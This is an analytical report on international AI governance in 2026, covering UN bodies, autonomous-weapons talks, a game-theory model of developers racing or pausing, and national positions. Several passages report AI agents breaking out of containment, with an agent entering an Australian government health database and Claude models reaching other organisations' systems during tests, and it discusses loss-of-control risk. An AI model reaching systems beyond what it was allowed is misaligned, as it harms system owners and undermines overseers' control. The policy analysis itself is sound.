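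The document that came out of Geneva was the Co-Chairs' Summary, written by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network sets out in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI, and closing them takes sustained investment.
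- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Almost any government could agree to all four, and none mentions frontier models, a testing regime or loss of control. Civil society groups had asked for much more in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that makes weapons of mass destruction more dangerous, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

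The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Panel's next annual report will inform it. The General Assembly's president has appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as co-chairs, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Unlike their predecessors, they must hold consultations among governments under resolution 79/325 to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

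These consultations come closer to what Guterres wants than any other step already on the UN's calendar. They fall within the year he set for a framework, and governments will have to agree on wording. But a list of priority areas could be as general as the summary from Geneva, and states that want detailed safeguards would need to widen the task. The resolution also sets no vote for the consultations. The co-chairs will probably seek everyone's agreement, which would give a large country a good chance of removing any sentence it dislikes.

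### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The fund is meant to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres asked for it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). His target of 3 billion US dollars (South Asian Herald, 2026) is large for a UN programme but equals about 0.6 percent of the nearly half a trillion dollars he said private investors put into AI infrastructure in 2025.

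Guterres presented financing options to the General Assembly in 2025, including philanthropy, cheap loans and donated computing time. In Geneva a year later, he said he would "shortly" submit his recommendations for the fund, which was still a proposal. Because the plan relies on voluntary funding, the Assembly's approval would not by itself raise the $3 billion.

A related network for building AI skills is further along. By July, more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to it, according to *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026). Its members share knowledge and training, which costs less than supplying computing power but also helps poorer countries less.

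### The talks on autonomous weapons

Because the Panel and the Dialogue cannot deal with military AI, governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts weapons considered excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The parties add rules on particular weapons in separate protocols, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people.

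The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. They have been discussing autonomous weapons for thirteen years. The review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was their last realistic chance to start negotiating a treaty before Guterres's 2026 deadline.

More than 100 states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort and proposed to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a binding treaty, according to Mills's *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (2026).

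Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, after an all-night session in which Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. They did not settle what the instrument would contain or whether it would be binding. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

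The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this with the bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks failed to produce either. Russia, the United States and Israel have joined neither ban, and they could well stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

The AI risk framework could stall in the same way if governments negotiate it by consensus. If they adopt it by majority vote, it could end up without the states that matter most, as the nuclear weapons ban did.

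### Which requests the existing bodies can carry out

| Guterres's request | What existing UN bodies can do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share information on safety risks | The Panel publishes evidence; governments compare experience at the Dialogue | A duty on companies or governments to disclose what they know |
| Cooperate on testing | The Panel reviews test methods | A body with access to unreleased models |
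| Agree on common safeguards | The 2027 consultations can name them as a priority | A mandate to write detailed standards |
| Create the conditions for responsible pacing | The Panel tracks AI capabilities and gaps in safety | Agreed limits, and anyone to apply them |
| Set up a framework with independent oversight | The 2027 consultations can prepare the ground | A mandate to negotiate it, and an overseer |
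| Be open about incidents and near misses | The Panel can explain incidents once the facts are available | A common reporting system and a body to investigate |
| Help every country apply safeguards | The skills network offers training | Money; the fund is still a proposal |
| Hold AI companies to account | Governments can discuss it at the Dialogue | Legal power over companies, which only governments have |
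| Ban lethal autonomous weapons | CCW parties can draft an instrument | Agreement to negotiate a treaty |

The existing UN bodies are strongest at gathering evidence and hosting discussion. Of the call's requests, independent oversight has the least to build on, because none of these bodies has the power to test, inspect or enforce.

The General Assembly could close some of these gaps with another resolution. The Panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", and the Assembly could ask it to compare safety tests or propose a common definition of a serious incident, both of which would suit a scientific body. Inspection is harder, because only American or Chinese law could make a company in California or Hangzhou admit inspectors.

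The Security Council could in principle impose such a duty on all states, subject to the veto. It held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of frontier AI on 23 September 2026. France, which organised the meeting, argued that the Council should deal with AI because the technology spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. But the meeting was a briefing, and neither the United States nor China has asked the Council for binding rules on AI.

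The limit to civilian AI also leaves a gap between the bodies' mandates. The Panel may study how a model can help a company find flaws in its software, but not how the same model can help an army attack an enemy's network. It left military AI out of its report and treated chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate wherever the military was involved. The CCW talks cover autonomous weapons but not, for example, military cyberattacks by AI agents. Guterres's appeal to manage existential risks together therefore includes dangers that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may examine in full.

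### Whether the new bodies are symbolic

Some specialists doubt that the Panel and the Dialogue will change much. At a private meeting on 23 July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming speakers, some participants found the discussion in Geneva abstract and did not see clearly how it would lead to action. They expected little of substance from the General Assembly in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions.

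Others at the meeting were more positive. They thought Geneva had given governments of developing countries their first real opportunity to shape AI governance, and that the Panel had moved the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety. Civil society groups also called the Dialogue "a welcome beginning" in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, but listed gaps for the second meeting to fill.

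The main argument for the new bodies is that governments need shared evidence before they can agree on rules. At the launch of the Dialogue in September 2025, Guterres called the Panel an "early-warning system and evidence engine" that would give countries more equal access to information. Most governments cannot test frontier models themselves, and without a source they trust, they would have to rely on what American or Chinese companies told them in negotiations. The Panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

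Climate policy offers some support for this order. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, also a scientific body that does not prescribe policy, published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later. Global emissions have still risen since. The panel's findings helped governments agree that there was a problem but could not force them to accept costly limits.

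Shared evidence helps more when governments disagree about facts, such as whether a test can detect a dangerous ability, than when they disagree about who should have power. The United States objected to the Panel on grounds of sovereignty before its members had written anything, and in the weapons talks Russia objected to negotiating at all.

The Panel's evidence dilemma is also a reason not to wait for complete evidence. How much evidence governments need depends on the rule. They would need much more before setting a threshold at which development must slow. They already have enough to require companies to report serious incidents, because little would be lost if the danger turned out to be small, and the reports would provide some of the evidence the Panel lacks.

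## The case for common international rules

Supporters of common rules argue that frontier AI can harm people in countries that had no part in building it, and that a developer or country that slows down alone falls behind those that don't. They say each therefore needs assurance that the others are slowing down too, and that only a shared agreement that outsiders can check will provide it.

### Harm across borders

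On the day the Security Council discussed frontier AI, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australian officials do not inspect how OpenAI tests or contains its agents in California, so they could only respond afterwards.

Several similar incidents had already come to light, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a code-sharing service for programmers. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. At Hugging Face, investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days.

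These incidents did limited damage, and some involved only American companies, so American law could cover them. But an agent that escapes onto the internet can reach a computer abroad as easily as one in the same country. A pathogen designed with a model's help would also spread across borders, wherever the developer was based. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called this a threat that "none can contain alone".

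The argument for common rules is strongest for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, where a country can suffer from an AI system that its own people never bought or used. Many other harms from AI don't need an international rule. For example, a government can decide for itself what chatbots may offer to children, because the companies have to do business in its country.

### Losing ground

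Frontier AI companies often describe themselves as caught in a race. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes to pace development through "collective action among frontier labs", which governments would help sustain by changing the companies' incentives and making monitoring easier.

Countries have a similar problem, because a government that slows its own developers may fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman acknowledged in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security.

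Bengio told the Council that the companies' race is "not a law of nature" but the result of their own choices. They had said they would slow down if they could, and he thought they could, but he added that "we shouldn't count on it". His case for rules therefore depends only on companies being unlikely to slow down on their own.

Altman offered some evidence for Bengio's position. He told the Council, "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," and promised that OpenAI would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A company with a lead can delay briefly without losing it, but a long delay is riskier because competitors can use the time to overtake it.

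### An illustration with two developers

An example with invented numbers shows why a voluntary pause is fragile. Two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. A higher number means a better result for the developer, counting both safety and commercial success.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
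| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A gets one point more by racing than by pausing, whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose A and B promise each other to pause. The promise doesn't change the payoffs, so each can still gain a point by breaking it. Each also knows that the other can do the same, and a side that keeps its promise while the other breaks it gets nothing.

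An agreement with checks and penalties changes the payoffs. Suppose a developer caught racing loses 2 points. If inspectors catch it with probability *q*, it loses 2*q* points on average. Racing gained it only 1 point, so pausing becomes the better choice once *q* is above one half. With a 10-point penalty, pausing is better once the chance of detection is above 10 percent. Without checks, *q* is zero, and even a huge penalty has no effect.

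Checks can also work without a formal penalty if A and B face the same choice repeatedly, with no known end. A developer that secretly races gains one point in each round until its rival finds out. If the rival then races too, both get 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so a developer that is caught quickly loses more than it gained. But if a few months' secret lead were enough to win the race for good, there might be no later rounds in which to lose points.

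More than two developers are racing to build frontier AI, and an agreement between two of them would come under strain if a third kept racing and caught up. This is the main reason to want common rules for all the countries where companies could build frontier AI, rather than a pact between a few firms.

### The assumption behind the argument

The argument depends on both developers being better off pausing together than racing together. If racing together were worth 3.5 to each instead of 1, each would still race, but both would prefer this to a joint pause, so neither would want an agreement.

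Someone could reasonably hold that view if they thought the danger was small or that delay would hold back major benefits. Altman and Amodei gave the Council examples of what a pause might delay. Altman said an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluid flow. Amodei described Anthropic's discovery of a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were "not a reason to pause", according to ABC News's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

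Bengio called the competition "a race where everyone loses". That would include the winner, because a developer that loses control of its system can be among the victims. In the example, racing alone might then be worth 2 points instead of 4. A developer that expected its rival to pause would do better to pause too, for 3 points rather than 2. It would race only if it thought its rival was more likely to race than to pause.

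Negotiators would need much less from an agreement if an AI race would harm even the winner. Each side would mainly need to know what the other is doing, and good inspections might be enough. If the winner would benefit, the agreement would also need penalties large enough to outweigh the benefit.

No one has measured these values. In the incidents of 2026, leading developers could not reliably contain their agents, which is a reason to think extra time for safety work would have some value. The incidents don't establish how likely a catastrophe is, and Bengio called the future "uncertain and debated" while insisting that the dangers were real and imminent.

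### What the Security Council heard

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting on 23 September. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed the fifteen members as guests without a vote.

Bengio warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman, who spoke after him, largely agreed but treated only concentration of power and loss of control as main dangers. Amodei emphasised loss of control and misuse, particularly for biological weapons. Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

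All four wanted to know more about incidents. Bengio asked for a shared way to report AI incidents and a common definition of an incident, which would make different companies' records comparable. Altman asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. He also wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

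Amodei asked for something narrower, a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. According to Xinhua, Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. Traces would help other companies spot the same behaviour in their own systems, but they can also contain working attack methods.

Voluntary disclosure has been inconsistent. According to Gizmodo, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known of another incident and had not disclosed it before the story appeared. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and said its request to see the findings before publication had been refused.

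Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Amodei wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published two days before the meeting, sets out Altman's plan at greater length. National and international standards would complement each other, and the United States would take the lead if its government were willing.

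Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, so a new ban would add most if it required governments to make AI companies prevent this kind of misuse. It would do little about the race, since no company needs to help build a biological weapon to stay ahead. But it would include authoritarian governments from the start, whereas the plan in Amodei's September essay started with companies and democracies.

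Bengio went further than the two chief executives. He wanted governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. A developer would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and, separately, safe to deploy. The developer would also have to carry liability insurance. Insurers would charge careless developers more, giving them a financial reason to take care. Insurance works less well for a catastrophe, because the damage could be more than any insurer could pay.

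Delangue proposed remedying the asymmetry with wider use of open-source AI, so that more people could defend themselves with the technology. This would be hard to reconcile with a licence or a pause, because nobody can recall a model's files once they are published. It would also benefit Hugging Face, whose business is hosting such models. Delangue supported stronger global standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he warned against basing decisions about AI on fear and science-fiction imagery. Barrot, who was chairing, had compared AI to HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

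### Britain and France

Barrot took a position close to Guterres's. He said the development of AI capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026). He urged countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight of safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

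Barrot said countries must now regulate AI, "just as with the atom back then," to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The comparison is not entirely encouraging, because the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, began work in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, put more weight on the AI companies' own warnings. He told the Council that their leaders were saying "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster, and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. In his view, countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation.

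Miliband said that Britain would make control of AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards, ABC News reported. The G20 includes most of the world's largest economies, among them the United States and China. It is much smaller than the UN, which could make agreement easier, but its declarations are not legally binding and most countries are not members.

Some countries without frontier AI developers also wanted action. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said the world must not let "today's hesitation" lead to "tomorrow's catastrophe". Two days before the meeting, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

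### Regulation or a pause

The four briefers, Altman, Amodei, Miliband and Barrot, all wanted companies to keep building AI under stronger rules, and to move more slowly where safety required it. None of them asked the Council for an immediate halt.

The day after the meeting, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing but said the situation needed "practical solutions". He wanted every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement. He also asked for licences before both development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets.

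OpenAI's plans conflict with that halt. The first goal listed in its standards proposal involves building an automated AI researcher, using it to work on safety, and finding ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop". Aguirre considers this the most dangerous kind of work, while OpenAI expects it to help make AI safe.

In a policy statement, OpenAI promises to press for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", even if that slows the progress of its own models. The statement does not specify what would trigger a stop or who would order it.

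Bengio's position lies between the two camps. Licensing is a form of regulation, but he also told the Council that the companies have "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks they admit. If he is right, no developer could currently show independent experts that a system with catastrophic potential was safe to train, and a strict licensing authority would have to refuse a licence for any such system. Altman set a similar test when he said that companies should not train models without a strong case that people will keep control of them. The main difference is that Altman is more confident than Bengio that a company can pass it.

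The argument from racing supports regulation as well as a pause, because safety measures also take time. If "pause" in the two-developer example means six extra months of testing, the same numbers apply, because the company that skips the tests releases its model first.

Aguirre's plan also casts doubt on the argument's last step, that only a shared agreement can give each side the assurance it needs. He wants every country to act immediately, without waiting for the others. If several large markets shut out unsafe companies, much as Macron later proposed, they could slow much of the industry without a treaty. But they would have little influence over a government that built AI for its own military.

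### Whether the leading companies would gain

Critics such as Palihapitiya suspect that Anthropic and its largest competitors want rules because they would benefit from them. Safety tests, legal staff and insurance cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. A company that helps write a test can favour one its own models pass. A joint pause could also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

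Critics can cite OpenAI's policy proposals for the United States. The company wants to require that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models, but says that CAISI should not "approve or block deployments", according to an excerpt in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Officials would learn more about OpenAI's models under this plan, but CAISI could not stop the company from releasing one, whereas Bengio's licence would give the authorities that power.

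Altman replied to the Council that standards should not entrench the leading companies and should support developers of both open and closed models, Stanciuc reported. He also said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" but need democratic processes and accountable governments. He did not say how the standards would avoid favouring large companies. One way is to apply them only to models above a high capability threshold, so that the richest developers bear the cost. That would protect small companies working on less capable systems, but not a new company trying to reach the frontier.

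Bengio responded to the related suspicion that the companies' warnings are a "marketing stunt". He said he understood the distrust, but that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of AI agents. He proposed scientific independence from the companies as the remedy. If the danger is real, the suspicion is a stronger argument against letting companies write the rules than against having rules.

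The fear that a pause would preserve the leaders' advantage is harder to answer because it concerns the assumption behind the whole argument. A joint pause may be worth 3 to the developer in front but much less to one that would have to stop while still behind. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council about unnamed powers seeking "digital hegemony". A country with that fear may want a share of the technology, or a guarantee that it can catch up, before it agrees to slow down.

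## The United States' case against global AI governance

US President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected international control of AI. Guterres asked the Assembly for cooperation on AI risks the same day. According to the Center on International Cooperation, AI came up in 128 of that week's 194 statements, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. Leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures. Neither the United States nor China signed their call, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

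### What Trump and Kratsios said

Early in the speech, Trump said his administration had worked to remove "every single unnecessary regulation" on American business (Roll Call, *Factbase Transcripts*). He took the same approach to AI, refusing to "stifle growth" of something he expected to be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He also described AI as a race and claimed a large lead over China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, using his new name for AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*).

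Trump acknowledged some risk, saying that "we have to be careful" and that every major new technology brings challenges. But he compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who, he said, had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. The 12-year figure goes back to a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel. The report found that emissions had to fall by almost half by 2030 to keep warming near 1.5°C, and did not predict that everyone would die. Even a badly wrong climate forecast would be little evidence about the danger from AI agents, which have already broken into other organisations' computers.

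White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States in the Security Council the next day. He opposed a pause and any "new global governance structure", ABC News reported. Guterres had asked for something like such a structure, but not for a pause. Kratsios accepted that governments should talk about AI but said their dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in the Council or elsewhere. He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in AI's benefits.

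This was established US policy. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. He offered cooperation among free-market economies instead of a global framework.

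### Growth and medical progress

If AI speeds up medical research, delaying it would mean that some people die waiting for cures that could have saved them. Amodei, who wants to slow the pace of AI development, estimated in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

This argument depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much a pause would reduce the chance of human extinction. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. If AI would eventually let doctors prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and a pause delayed this by a year, then by a rough estimate about 600,000 more people would die. With 8.2 billion people alive, a year of extra safety work would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of extinction by about one in 14,000. If AI would prevent a fifth of all deaths, the reduction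 would have to be about one in 700.

Nobody knows how much a year of safety work would reduce the risk. People who put the danger at several percent could justify a long delay, but those who put it near zero will see only the losses from waiting. The calculation probably overstates those losses, because new drugs still need clinical trials and researchers could keep using existing models during a pause.

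Economic growth by itself is a weaker reason to accept risk than the prospect of longer lives. In a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (*The AI Dilemma*, 2023), extra income matters less to people as they get richer, so under many assumptions they would accept only a small risk of extinction for faster growth. They would accept a much larger risk for longer lives, which don't lose their value in the same way.

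The argument also applies much more to some of Guterres's requests than to others. Holding back development until safety work is done could delay a discovery, but incident reporting would hardly slow research.

### Falling behind China

According to the Scientific Panel, the United States has about five times as much of the world's largest-scale AI computing power as China. Its lead in models is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. If the United States stopped developing models for a year while China continued, it could lose that lead.

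This is a good argument against pausing alone, which Guterres also opposes, but it is less clearly an argument against a joint agreement. If the winner of the race takes everything, China has as much reason to fear losing as the United States does, and both might prefer a deal to the risk of losing. Trump's claim of a large lead matters because a country confident of winning gives up more by agreeing to stop, but a lead of a few months doesn't justify much confidence.

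### Whether rivals would comply

The United States might prefer a joint pause to a race and still refuse to sign an agreement if it expected China to cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought governments would take the dangers of AI seriously only once they also saw how much military and economic power was at stake. By then, he argued, a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up, so each would be strongly tempted to break a treaty. He wanted the United States to build a lead large enough that it could give up part of it to work on safety.

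This fear has some historical basis. The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then secretly built the largest programme in the world, with tens of thousands of employees. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

However, the convention had no inspectors. The Soviet programme shows that a government can cheat for decades on an agreement that nobody checks, but it is little evidence of how governments would behave under one with inspections. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework in September 2026. That is a reason to open negotiations, though the United States still wouldn't know whether China would keep its word.

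### Rules by distant bodies

American voters cannot remove the head of an international agency as they can a president or a senator. Kratsios had made sovereignty part of the US case a year earlier, when he told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. Russia's deputy ambassador took a similar position at the September 2026 meeting. He wanted people to keep control of AI but said each state should decide on its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭.

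The United States can decline to ratify a treaty and can veto any binding decision of the Security Council, so its sovereignty has strong legal protection. Kratsios's worry about drift, in which a general framework grows into something stricter, is more plausible. The 1992 climate convention set no binding targets for cutting emissions, but five years later its parties added them for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol. However, the United States never ratified the protocol, so the American target never became binding.

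International rules can still affect American companies if foreign governments make compliance a condition of doing business, as Macron has proposed. Staying out of the talks wouldn't prevent this, and it would give the United States less say over the rules.

The accountability argument also applies to people outside the United States. Australians could not vote on the American rules that governed OpenAI when one of its agents got into their government's health statistics. An international agreement would give their government some influence over such rules, although Australian voters would find it no easier than American voters to remove an official in Geneva.

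### A regulator with too much power

A body that could stop anyone in the world from building advanced AI would be extremely powerful. A government or company that gained control of it could exempt itself and hold back everyone else. Trump's phrase "globalist scheme" suggests this fear, and several scholars outside the administration have made the argument in more detail.

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that people might accept a world government to protect themselves from other catastrophes and then be unable to get rid of it. When there are many countries, people living under a dictatorship can see that others live better, and some can escape. Caplan guessed that a worldwide totalitarian state had a 0.1 percent chance of emerging within a thousand years and lasting at least that long if the number of countries did not fall,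 and a 25 percent chance if only one country remained. An AI agreement among 193 sovereign states would be very far from the single government he feared.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised an objection that applies to more modest plans. They argued that restricting advanced AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems, so one failure could do widespread damage. They preferred making society more resilient, for instance by using AI to find and fix software flaws. They also doubted that AI would suddenly escape human control, though if it did, better defences might come too late.

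An overseer's power depends on its design. An office that collects incident reports would have little power over anyone. A single agency that licensed every frontier model would need a limited remit and courts to review its decisions. A network of national regulators using common tests would spread power more widely, but one country could ignore it more easily.

An AI race can also concentrate power. If Trump is right that whoever wins the race wins everything, a single government or company could become stronger than any regulator Guterres has described. ABC News reported that Altman and Amodei both asked the Security Council to keep AI's power from ending up in one company or country.

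### Which assumption the US position denies

The case for common rules depends on two assumptions, that both sides would be better off pausing together than racing together and that checks could keep them to an agreement. The argument from growth contradicts the first. If the danger is small and the benefits of speed are large, an agreement does harm even when everyone keeps it, so better inspections would not help.

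The argument about cheating is only that an agreement would not hold. In the earlier example with two developers, each got 3 points if both paused, 1 if both raced, and 0 if it paused while the other raced. Suppose the two are now the United States and China, and the United States keeps its promise to pause while China secretly races with probability *p*. The United States then gets 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than the 1 point it would get in a race as long as *p* is below two-thirds.

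The result changes if losing the race would be a disaster. Suppose it would leave the United States with −6 points instead of 0. Its average from the agreement then falls to 3 − 9*p*, which is better than racing only if *p* is below two-ninths, or about 22 percent. A government could therefore want a joint pause, think China would probably comply, and still be right to refuse the agreement.

Objections about sovereignty and concentrated power concern harm from the institution itself. In this example, if every country complied, the agreement would still be worthwhile as long as that harm came to less than 2 points for each country. Negotiators could reduce the harm by giving the overseer fewer powers, but it would then catch fewer countries cheating.

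### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's tone changed during the autumn. In mid-September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but by 22 September he was calling for care. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under his director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

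On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. But he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump had become more willing to admit that AI posed dangers and to accept some limits in principle. He still opposed strong regulation and judged any limit by its effect on the race with China. He did not endorse a UN framework or an independent overseer in any of these remarks. "Guardrails" could mean company safeguards, American rules or an understanding with China, which was in talks with his government.

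The Trump administration objects much more to sharing power over AI companies with other countries than to having that power itself. In the September post that called AI fears a hoax, Trump claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. His administration had already delayed the release of an Anthropic model.

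### The supporters' reply on cheating

Trump's condition about China makes the risk of cheating the hardest objection for supporters of common rules to answer. Guterres proposes checks rather than trust. Those checks would have to cover whether countries keep their promises as well as whether AI models are safe.

Early detection would greatly reduce the harm from cheating. Suppose inspectors discovered a secret Chinese project soon enough for the United States to resume work and end up with half a point, instead of losing 6. The agreement would then be better than a race as long as the chance of cheating was below 80 percent, compared with 22 percent without inspections. The United States could insist on the right to leave as soon as inspectors found a violation or China refused to admit them.

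Governments could also begin with steps that would do them little harm if the other side cheated. If the United States reported its serious AI incidents and China hid its own, the United States would get less information than it gave, but it would not have slowed any research, and it could withhold technical details that might help a rival. A limit on training is much riskier to accept on trust, because a few months of undetected work could erase the American lead.

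## The case for equal access and national choice, made by China and developing countries

China, Brazil, South Korea and Barbados all want the UN to help govern AI, which the United States opposes. The four disagree about much else, but each worries that a few countries or companies will keep most of the power over AI or most of its benefits. Some of the four fear that common rules could make this worse.

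The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a precedent for such rules. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and obliged every other party not to acquire them. In return, it promised the others help with peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament, but all five still have their weapons. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and built its own nuclear weapons. A limit on frontier AI could cause similar resentment if existing developers kept their best models and nobody else could legally build equally capable ones.

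### China's objection to technology blocs

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that every country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market, as Xinhua reported. He objected to exclusive "small circles" that force other countries to take sides. He said they hold back smaller countries' development, and that they also split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, which he called a hidden danger to global security. This is close to Guterres's warning about a Great Fracture.

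Fu named no country, but the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and leads the supply-chain partnership Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by the summer, according to Tanner and colleagues. In November, Fu told the Council that states should avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and creating technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

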